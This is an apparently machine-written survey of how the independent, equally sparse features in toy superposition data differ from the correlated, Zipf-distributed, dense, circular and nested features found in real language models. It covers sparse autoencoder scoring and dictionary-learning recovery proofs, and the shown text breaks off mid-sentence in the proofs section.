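# Independent, equally sparse features in toy superposition data and correlated, hierarchical features in real language models

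## Features, superposition and the standard recipe for toy data

Toy superposition data are artificial vectors that stand in for the internal activity of a neural network. A researcher chooses a set of features, gives each one a direction, decides at random which features are present in each sample, and adds up their directions. Because the researcher knows the features in advance, they can check whether a method for finding features works, which nobody can do on a trained language model. The usual recipe makes every feature appear independently of the others and equally often. In real language, a text about golden retrievers is also a text about dogs, and some subjects come up far more often than others. So a method that can't handle correlated or unequally common features can succeed on toy data and fail on a language model.

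### Features as directions

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of these vectors, such as the text being in French or the token naming a famous person. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation as linear if the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. The best-known evidence for linear representations comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The features can still be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, because only the step from features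 to activation has to be linear.

A space with $n$ dimensions fits only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. When one feature fires, every feature whose direction overlaps with it seems to fire a little too, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most samples, two overlapping features rarely fire at once and interference does little harm.

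Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network. It was trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them using a final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of samples, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

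The researchers knew the five features in that experiment because they had made them up. No such list exists for a language model, and even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the last, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It captures the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" is a mixture of two, but it gives no procedure for deciding which of the directions extracted by some method are real features.

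Researchers have substitutes, such as testing whether an extracted direction helps to classify sentiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) object in *SynthSAEBench* that these scores vary so much between training runs that they hide small improvements, and that a poor score doesn't show why the method did poorly. They argue that a method is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails on planted features, where activations are sums of feature directions by construction. Success on planted features, however, is evidence for a method only to the extent that those features are as hard to separate as the real ones.

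### Sparse autoencoders

The method under test is nearly always a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units, called latents. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes the values of the latents,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and the decoder adds up one direction $d_j$ for each latent, in proportion to its value:

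$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most latents at zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. A latent fires on a sample when $z_j > 0$. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number that fire on a sample is its L0. In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

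The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the L1 penalty. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between lower error and fewer, smaller latent values. Without some pressure toward sparsity, the problem would have infinitely many solutions, because an SAE usually has many more latents than $x$ has dimensions. The hope is that the sparse solution is also the true one, with each $d_j$ lying along a real feature direction.

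SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **L1** SAEs use a ReLU for $\sigma$ together with the penalty above, which also shrinks the latents that ought to be large.
- **TopK** SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest latents on each sample, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
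- **BatchTopK** SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ samples, so that one sample can use more latents than another.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size.

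When training an SAE with an L1 penalty, researchers usually hold the decoder directions at length one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the SAE could otherwise make all its latents small and its decoder directions long, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. A BatchTopK SAE replaces the competition within a batch with a single fixed threshold after training. Otherwise, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the latents that fire on an input would depend on the other inputs in the batch.

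### Scoring an SAE against planted features

Feature recovery compares directions. For a planted direction $f_i$, it is the cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that some latent points exactly along the feature. The formula takes the best match because an SAE learns its latents in no particular order, so latent 7 need not correspond to feature 7. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, averaged this quantity over all planted features and called the result the mean max cosine similarity.

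In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature, so a score at that level means that the SAE has learned nothing. Features can also get partial credit when a latent points midway between two of them. If the two features are at right angles and no other latent is closer to either, both score 0.71 although the SAE has found neither. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a stricter version of the score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs latents and features one to one before averaging, so that a single latent cannot count for two features.

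A latent can point in the right direction and still fire on the wrong samples. To test for this, one treats the latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

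Say a feature fires on 25 samples out of 100, and the latent fires on 20 of those and on 10 of the other 75. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73.

Explained variance measures reconstruction alone:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation. Researchers can compute it without knowing the true features, so they rely on it heavily for language models. However, it is a weak guide to whether an SAE has recovered those features. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per sample could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure. Conjecture's researchers saw a milder form of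 this problem in practice when an L1 penalty that was too small gave low reconstruction error but poor recovery.

### The standard generator

The program that produces toy data, the generator, has a simple core. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each sample is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, c_i\, f_i .$$

The generator picks the planted directions $f_i$ at random once and keeps them fixed. For each feature in each sample, it independently sets $b_i$ to 1 with probability $p_i$ and to 0 otherwise, and draws a positive magnitude $c_i$. In the simpler of their two settings, Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and give each a firing probability of 0.00625, so an average of 20 features fire per sample.

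The formula is older than research on superposition and comes from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing that looks for a set of building blocks (the dictionary) such that each signal can be assembled from only a few of them. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked when minimising an L1 criterion could find the dictionary that had generated the data. Their proofs required a random model of the coefficients, so they used the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which multiplies a coin flip, with the same probability $p$ for every entry, by a draw from a standard Gaussian.

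They needed the coin to make some coefficients exactly zero. With a smooth distribution, even one sharply peaked at zero, no coefficient would ever be exactly zero, and the best solution under the L1 criterion could be close to the true dictionary but never equal to it. They chose the Gaussian mainly because it let them do all the proofs with elementary probability, and they expected other distributions to give the same results.

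*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) also used the model, allowing a wider range of magnitudes but keeping a single firing probability for all entries. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) studied it alongside a model in which exactly $s$ coefficients are nonzero in every sample. Under the coin-flip model, the number varies, and occasionally a sample has a great many active features. All three works study dictionaries with exactly as many elements as the signal has dimensions, so there is no superposition in the sense used in interpretability research.

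*Toy Models of Superposition* brought the same kind of data into interpretability, but with more features than dimensions. A feature's value was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so it could no longer be negative. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary in a footnote, and say that an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural. They set only the values of the features, and the small network learned its own directions for them. In the part of the paper on "uniform superposition", all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues say they started with this case because it is much easier to reason about and has fewer variables to track. The paper also includes experiments with correlated features.

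Some early toy data departed from the simple recipe. Conjecture's report, which tested SAEs on planted directions, used features that tended to fire together, with frequencies that fell off exponentially from one feature to the next. The SAEs recovered the planted directions, which somewhat surprised the researchers. The independent version still became the default. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the Bernoulli-Gaussian model the standard synthetic setting of SAE research, and it remains in use. For example, in the benchmark that Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built for *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, every feature fires independently and with the same probability.

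### What the recipe assumes

The recipe makes three assumptions, and each has its attractions.

When features fire independently, knowing which other features are present doesn't help predict whether a given feature is. Independent data is easy to produce because the generator needs only one probability per feature. A generator with correlations must specify in some way how each of the 5.1 million pairs among 3,200 features behaves. Independence also helps with proofs. The argument of Spielman and colleagues relies on the fact that two sparse, independent features rarely fire on the same samples. Any mixture of the two is then active on clearly more samples than either feature alone, so a search for the sparsest explanation recovers the unmixed features. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, a feature fires about 6,250 times in a million samples and coincides with any particular other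 feature about 39 times.

When every feature fires with the same probability, one number describes the sparsity of the whole dataset. The features are also interchangeable, so each gets the same amount of training data, and an average recovery of 0.9 describes a typical feature. With unequal frequencies, the average could be 0.9 even if recovery failed completely on all the rare features.

Two features are nested if one, the child, fires only when the other, the parent, does, as "dog" does with "animal". The standard toy data has no nesting, so each of any two features fires on some samples without the other, and the list of planted features is the obvious right answer for a method to return.

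Not all of these assumptions can be dropped separately. A generator can give each feature its own probability and still keep the features independent. It can also correlate two features without nesting them, by making them fire together often while each sometimes fires alone. But nesting, where a child feature fires only when its parent does, violates both independence and equal frequency. The child's firing depends on the parent's, and the child must also fire less often, because if the two fired equally often they would always fire together and no data could distinguish them.

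### A parent and a child

Suppose a parent feature fires on 25% of samples and a child feature fires on 5%. If the two are independent, they fire together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of samples. To make the child fire only when the parent does, without changing either frequency, the generator activates the child on 20% of the samples where the parent fires, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

| Share of samples on which | Independent | Nested |
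| --- | --- | --- |
| both fire | 1.25% | 5% |
| only the parent fires | 23.75% | 20% |
| only the child fires | 3.75% | 0% |
| neither fires | 71.25% | 75% |

Each feature fires as often in one dataset as in the other, and the average number firing at once is also the same. But the correlation between the features rises from 0 to about 0.40, which is the highest value these two frequencies permit, even though it looks moderate.

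The row for the child alone matters most. In a million independent samples, 37,500 contain the child without its parent, three quarters of the child's appearances. If we set every magnitude to 1 and ignore all other features, the nonzero activations fall on three points: the parent's direction $f_P$, the child's direction $f_C$, and the sum $f_P + f_C$. The samples at $f_C$ are direct evidence that the child has its own direction. Nesting removes those samples and leaves only $f_P$ and $f_P + f_C$.

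A different pair of features would produce the same two points on the same samples. One has direction $f_P$ and means "an animal other than a dog", the other has direction $f_P + f_C$ and means "a dog", and they never fire together. The activations alone do not distinguish this pair from the planted one, so which pair is recovered depends on the method. An SAE is biased towards using few latents, which can lead to feature absorption, where the latent for a general feature does not fire on some cases because a more specific latent includes the general direction.

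## How features occur in trained language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers checking the standard recipe usually count the latents of a trained SAE instead. Fewer studies use human labels, such as a word's part of speech, or text statistics.

The toy data's assumption that only a few features fire at once does seem to hold in real language models. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) applied sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, to the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 models and found the embeddings much sparser than Gaussian noise. Their method estimates how many features are active at a time, but not how often each one fires or which ones fire together.

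### Why latents are imperfect stand-ins

A latent can fire at a different rate from the feature it represents. In the earlier example of a nested parent and child, complete absorption would make the parent's latent fire on 20% of samples instead of 25%, and never together with the child's latent. The correlation between the latents would be about −0.11, compared with 0.40 between the features. Someone who counted how often the latents fire would conclude that the two features tend not to occur together.

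Splitting and hedging distort the counts in other ways. When a wider SAE splits one latent into several more specific ones, each fires less often than the original, so the firing rates depend on the width the researcher chose. A hedging latent can fire when any of several correlated features is present, so it fires too often. In a TopK SAE, the researcher sets the average rate directly. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, latents fire on an average of 0.39% of tokens whatever the model's features are like, so only the spread around that average is informative.

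Counts of the rarest latents are especially unreliable. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports that when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 16 million latents, 90% of the latents never fired, and that special measures during training cut this share to 7%. The difference must come from how the SAEs were trained, because the language model's features can't have changed.

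### A few common features and very many rare ones

Word frequencies are a natural comparison for feature frequencies. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. According to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), almost all natural languages approximately obey the law. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) gives an exponent of 1.08 for human text, where 1 would be Zipf's law exactly.

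The firing frequencies of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents follow a power law over part of their range. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, then counted how often each latent fired on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the ranking, frequency was proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.00 and −1.20. The rarest latents fired even less often than this power law predicts. But 100,000 tokens are too few to measure very rare features, since a feature that occurs on one in a million tokens would probably not appear at all.

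Ayonrinde fitted a slightly more flexible curve to SAEs released by Gao and colleagues, in which the frequency of the latent at rank $i$ is

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}} .$$

The constant $\beta$ flattens the curve among the most common latents. For activations of the size found in GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde obtained $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$. With those values, the most common latent fires about 2,600 times as often as the one ranked 20,000th. In the standard recipe, all features fire equally often. English words fit the same formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2.7$.

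Past about rank 20,000, the latents in these SAEs also fell below the curve. Ayonrinde attributes this to training, because a latent that seldom fires receives few updates, so it stays useless and fires even less. A similar process might explain the rest of the curve. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to fire often early in training get the most refinement and become useful on more tokens. If this explains most of the curve, SAE training could produce a power law even when the underlying features are equally common.

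Ayonrinde's other experiment is evidence against that. A Feature Choice SAE gives each latent a quota of tokens in every batch, and the latent fires on the tokens that match it best. Ayonrinde compared equal quotas with quotas that followed a Zipf curve, using layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Equal quotas would make every latent fire on about 12 tokens in a batch of 1,536, however common or rare its feature was. The Zipf quotas did better by more than 10% of loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

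If features were equally common, equal quotas should have worked well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unequal frequencies than a fitted curve is, but it doesn't show that Zipf's law is the right unequal distribution, because Ayonrinde compared only two distributions. The comparison may also have been biased against equal quotas, because Ayonrinde's usual procedure starts from an SAE trained without quotas, whose latents could already have settled at unequal frequencies.

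*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly Zipfian statistics in models trained to search documents, so the pattern isn't confined to models that generate text. These statistics still come from counting SAE latents, but word frequencies provide a check that needs no SAE, at least for features that represent individual words. A language model has to represent which token it is reading, and a feature for a particular word will be as common or rare as the word. This may be why the exponents from layer 2 of Gemma are so close to the exponent for word frequencies. Word counts are little help for more abstract features, such as irony.

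The designers of synthetic data face the same problem. SynthSAEBench uses Zipfian frequencies by default, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify with research on word frequencies and Ayonrinde's measurements of latents. To the extent that they rely on those measurements, they are testing SAEs on data modelled on the output of other SAEs.

### Features that are on much of the time

Dense latents, at the other end of the distribution, fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that SAE training was at fault, but something in a particular subspace of the model's activations also causes them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead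 removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as before. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a near-opposite partner. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting such a pair as two sparse features would be misleading, because the model may be representing a single quantity that is present on every token. The standard generator has no features like this, since its planted features are either absent or positive.

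Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six kinds. In the table, AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Kind | What it tracks | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole input | rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | the main topic of the moment, which differs between texts | steering moves the generated text towards that topic |
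| Nullspace | signals with little direct effect on which token comes next | removing some of them changes how spread out the predictions are |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | this label predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents |
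| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Latents that track part of speech, or position in a sentence or paragraph, are mostly in early layers. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the end of the model. Some of these findings don't depend on when the SAE marks a latent as active. For position, Sun and colleagues compared distances in the text with the projection of the activation onto the latent's direction. Every token has a position, and a large share of tokens are nouns or verbs, so a model that represents these properties must have some features that are far from sparse.

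A context-binding latent may mark whichever topic is current and have no fixed meaning of its own, whereas a planted feature in toy data keeps the same identity in every sample. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the directions of such latents and used a second language model to judge whether the new text matched examples of what the latent fires on. The verdict was uncertain in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

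Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that dense latents fire together so often that an SAE could reconstruct the activations equally well from other directions in the same subspace. It would then be impossible to tell from the activations which directions are the true features, as it was for the parent and child in the toy example.

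### Features that fire together and features that exclude each other

Much less work has examined which features fire together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) describes this structure as largely unexamined. It builds a graph for each latent of an SAE on GPT-2 small, linking tokens that appear near one another around the latent's strong activations, and then groups latents with similar graphs. The groups included latents for punctuation, for particular languages and scripts, and for code-like templates. Latents in the same group fire in similar contexts, so they probably sometimes fire together, but the graphs don't measure how often.

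*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts pairs of latents that occur in the same sentence, and also in the same paragraph or chapter of a textbook. It treats a latent as present in a sentence if its value on any token exceeds a threshold set for that latent. The resulting graphs contain dense regions specific to particular chapters, and concepts that link them.

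A sample in toy data corresponds to the activation at one token, so counting how often latents fire in the same sentence can overstate the correlation that makes features hard to separate. Two latents can fire on different tokens of a sentence, and an SAE separates these easily because it processes one token at a time. Token counts can instead understate the correlation, because absorption stops some latents from firing together even when their features occur together.

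Text statistics again provide evidence without an SAE. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by "is a" relations, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. For words $i$ and $j$ they computed

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the words appear near each other and $P_i P_j$ is what it would be if they were independent. On average, $M$ fell off exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between the words in the hierarchy, and they fitted the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$. Converted back into probabilities, this means that words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as independent words would. At two steps the ratio is about 1.2, and at three it is 1.05. Features for these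 words will inherit some of this correlation, although here too the words are near each other and not on the same token.

Other features hardly ever fire together. For example, a token that names March doesn't also name April. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Nava and Wyart note that word co-occurrence can produce such circles.

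A circle doesn't fit the toy recipe, in which separate features fire independently. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Neither is possible for points spread around a circle. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, so the coordinates depend on each other, and both are nonzero almost everywhere. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction rather than by when they fired, so their circles are evidence about how the model arranges related concepts but don't show how often any two latents fire together.

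A circle can also represent either a continuous quantity or a few separate values, and a generator would have to treat these differently. Engels and colleagues favoured the continuous interpretation for weekdays, partly because mentioning an early or late time of day moved the representation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B without an SAE. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation along the circle, the model's predicted hour hardly changed.

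The activations on 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday fell into seven clusters, with almost none in between. Realistic synthetic data for weekdays would therefore have seven mutually exclusive features, with directions arranged in a ring.

### Evidence for nesting

Some properties are nested by definition. For example, any token that begins with "cu" also begins with "c". Sun and colleagues found latents for both properties at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The broader one fires on 14% of tokens and the narrower one on 0.6%. But they attribute the narrower latents to feature splitting. If they are right, the model may have only one feature here. Researchers have mostly used geometry to test whether models have nested features.

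In the toy example, samples with the child lie at $f_P + f_C$, so subtracting the parent's direction leaves $f_C$, which is at right angles to $f_P$ or nearly so. Park, Choe and colleagues reached the same prediction by another route in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They reasoned that moving a representation from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model has in mind without changing the probability that it is an animal. For a parent concept with vector $v_P$ and a child concept with vector $v_C$, this implies

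$$\cos(v_C - v_P,\; v_P) \approx 0 .$$

Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma 2B, using the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. The cosine was close to zero for true parents and children in WordNet, and clearly different for shuffled parents. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also reports a right angle, and a cosine similarity of about 0.72 between child and parent, averaged over layers and WordNet pairs. These figures imply that the part specific to the child is about as long as the parent's vector. The toy example with all magnitudes set to 1 and perpendicular directions would give a cosine similarity of 0.71.

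The geometry of nested toy data looks realistic, at least for everyday nouns, but this may not be evidence of nested firing. Nava and Wyart also constructed artificial word vectors from their fitted curve alone, in which the similarity of two words depends only on how many steps separate them. These vectors approximately passed the test too. The number of steps from "owl" to "bird" is the same as from "bird" to "owl", so the curve doesn't encode which word is broader. A model could therefore show the right angle because related words occur in similar contexts, without having an "animal" feature that fires on every animal.

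Word counts can't settle this either. A nested child and parent fire together $1/p$ times as often as independent features would, where $p$ is the parent's firing probability, so the ratio is 100 for a parent that fires on 1% of tokens. The ratio of 1.8 for neighbouring words is much smaller, but writers who mention an owl seldom add that it is a bird, even though a model might activate its "bird" feature every time.

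Mathematics allows a more direct test because its definitions fix which concepts include which. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, had a language model write texts about each of 97 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings. A structure's concept vector was the average activation at the end of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. If a general structure's feature fires in texts about its special cases, those texts should score higher on the general structure's vector than texts about an unrelated structure.

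Gangloff compared pairs at the same distance in the graph of definitions, so that relatedness alone couldn't produce the effect. In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, no better than chance. The vectors reflected how closely related two structures were, but simple word statistics captured that at least as well. The right angle that Park and colleagues predicted didn't appear either, even with their method of estimating the vectors. One possible reason is that these concepts often have names several tokens long and get their meaning from longer passages, whereas the WordNet tests used common words.

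The models may still have the information despite this failure. Gangloff also trained a labelled probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, leaving out the structure under test. The hardest false statements were about objects that belong to a broader structure but not to the one named. On these, the AUC was about 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.98 for the 32-billion one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts scored only 0.20 on structures it hadn't seen. The labels come from mathematics and involve no SAE, so absorption can't distort them. But the probe detects whether a statement is true, using one direction for every structure, which is different from finding a "group" feature that fires whenever a more specific kind of group comes up.

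Another of Gangloff's measurements comes closer to this. For each structure, Gangloff took questions such as "Is x a c?" and averaged the activations at the object's name, which comes before the structure's name. The difference between the averages for members and non-members gives a direction for that structure. On objects left out of the averages, these directions separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89. The model therefore represents something about an object's broader categories as soon as it reads the object's name, as one would expect if it had nested features.

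In ordinary texts about the objects, however, the same directions got at most two of six close comparisons right. One such comparison was whether the integers or a certain non-commutative group is the better example of a commutative group. The directions may track general resemblance rather than exact membership. It is therefore still an assumption that a parent feature in a language model fires on every sample where its child fires, as it does in nested toy data.

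## What recovery proofs assume, and why nesting breaks them

Researchers in dictionary learning have proved that sparse methods can recover the true features when these are independent, and in some cases when they are dependent. Nested features, where the parent always fires with its child, violate the conditions of most of these proofs. For an SAE, one can also calculate that when features are nested, a wrong set of latents has a lower loss than the right one.

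### Guarantees for independent features

The proofs by Gribonval and Schnass, by Spielman and colleagues, and by Wu and Yu allow no more features than dimensions. Later proofs allow superposition. The one closest to SAE training comes from Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*. They study the loss

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_j z_j d_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j| ,$$

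averaged over samples. This is nearly the loss of an L1 SAE. The main difference is that an optimiser looks for the best $z$ on each sample, whereas an SAE has to make do with one pass through its encoder. They prove that, with high probability, the loss has a local minimum close to the planted dictionary, even if the data contain some noise and outliers.

The proof shows only that the loss has a local minimum near the true features. Training could still stop elsewhere, and a different dictionary might have a lower loss. The proof also requires the planted directions to overlap very little. If $k$ features fire at once, the absolute cosine similarities between any feature and any $k$ others must add up to at most 1/4. Even the standard toy data of Korznikov and colleagues don't meet this condition, since they have about 20 features firing at once in 100 dimensions. Two random directions there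 have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.08 on average, so 20 such similarities add up to about 1.6.

Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2018), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, prove a result for the coin-flip model itself. Write $h_i$ for the value of feature $i$ in a sample, so that $x = \sum_i h_i f_i$. Their method averages every product of four entries of $x$ and subtracts what Gaussian data would give. If the $h_i$ are independent and average zero, this leaves

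$$\sum_i \kappa_i\; f_i\otimes f_i\otimes f_i\otimes f_i, \qquad \kappa_i=\mathbb{E}[h_i^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]^2 ,$$

where $\otimes$ stands for the array of all products of entries. Each term involves only one feature, because independence makes the cross-terms between features cancel. An iterative procedure can then extract the directions one at a time.

With $m$ features, of which $s$ fire on an average sample, the method needs on the order of $m^2 s$ samples and recovers the directions with a small error that shrinks as the dimension $n$ grows. However, the guarantee applies when $m$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, and the number of random restarts grows roughly as $m^{(m/n)^2}$. With 32 times as many features as dimensions, as in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the exponent is about 1,000. The theorem therefore shows that independent features are recoverable in principle, but it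 gives no reason to expect that a method can recover them with little compute when superposition is heavy.

### Guarantees for dependent features

Anandkumar and colleagues also extend their result to features that aren't independent. Apart from a condition that fixes the scale of the features, they require, for any two different features,

$$\mathbb{E}[h_i^2 h_j^2]\le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[h_i^3 h_j]=0 .$$

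Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\tau$ can be at most $p/n$ for features that fire with probability $p$.

If a feature's value is always 1 or −1 when it fires, the first expectation is the probability that both features fire. The condition then means that when one feature fires, any particular other feature also fires at most about $1/n$ of the time, which is 1% in 100 dimensions. Independent features that fire on 0.625% of samples satisfy this, but a nested child and its parent don't, because the parent fires every time the child does.

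The second condition is that each feature is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever values the other features take. Then $\mathbb{E}[h_i^3 h_j]$ is zero even for two features that always fire together. In superposition toy data, features are never negative, so the expectation is above zero for any two features that ever fire together. Subtracting each feature's average activation first makes it zero for independent features, but generally not for correlated ones.

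Random signs simplify the algebra, and they also provide evidence that separates a child feature from its parent. Suppose the parent and child directions are perpendicular, and each active feature takes the value 1 or −1 at random. Samples containing the child then include $f_P - f_C$ as well as $f_P + f_C$. With the planted directions, either sample needs latent values whose sizes add up to 2. If $(f_P+f_C)/\sqrt2$ replaces the child's direction, this total falls to 1.41 for the sum but rises to 3.41 for the difference. The average is then 2.41, so an L1 penalty favours the planted directions. If features are never negative, $f_P - f_C$ never occurs, and the penalty favours the wrong direction.

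Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, ask how little one needs to assume about which features fire together. They keep the random signs and assume that a feature's value has magnitude at least 1 whenever it fires. Their method tests each candidate direction by taking its inner product with many samples. If the candidate is a true feature direction, nearly all the results are either close to 0, when the feature is absent, or at least about 1 in magnitude, when it is present. The hard part is proving that a wrong direction would produce a noticeable number of results in between.

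Recovery proofs assume that, for any small group of other features, each feature fires on some samples where none of that group fires. A nested child feature violates this assumption whenever the group includes its parent, because the child fires only when the parent does.

If the values are exactly 1 or −1, it is enough instead that any three features fire together on at least a few samples. Nested features can meet this condition, so the random signs again make up for the missing samples. Mutually exclusive features can't meet it, and the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B seem to be mutually exclusive.

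These conditions are sufficient for recovery, and data that violate them may still be recoverable. But Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also describe data in which every *pair* of features fires together on many samples and recovery is nevertheless impossible. Four perpendicular features are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose that exactly two of them fire on each sample, with random signs, and consider the directions

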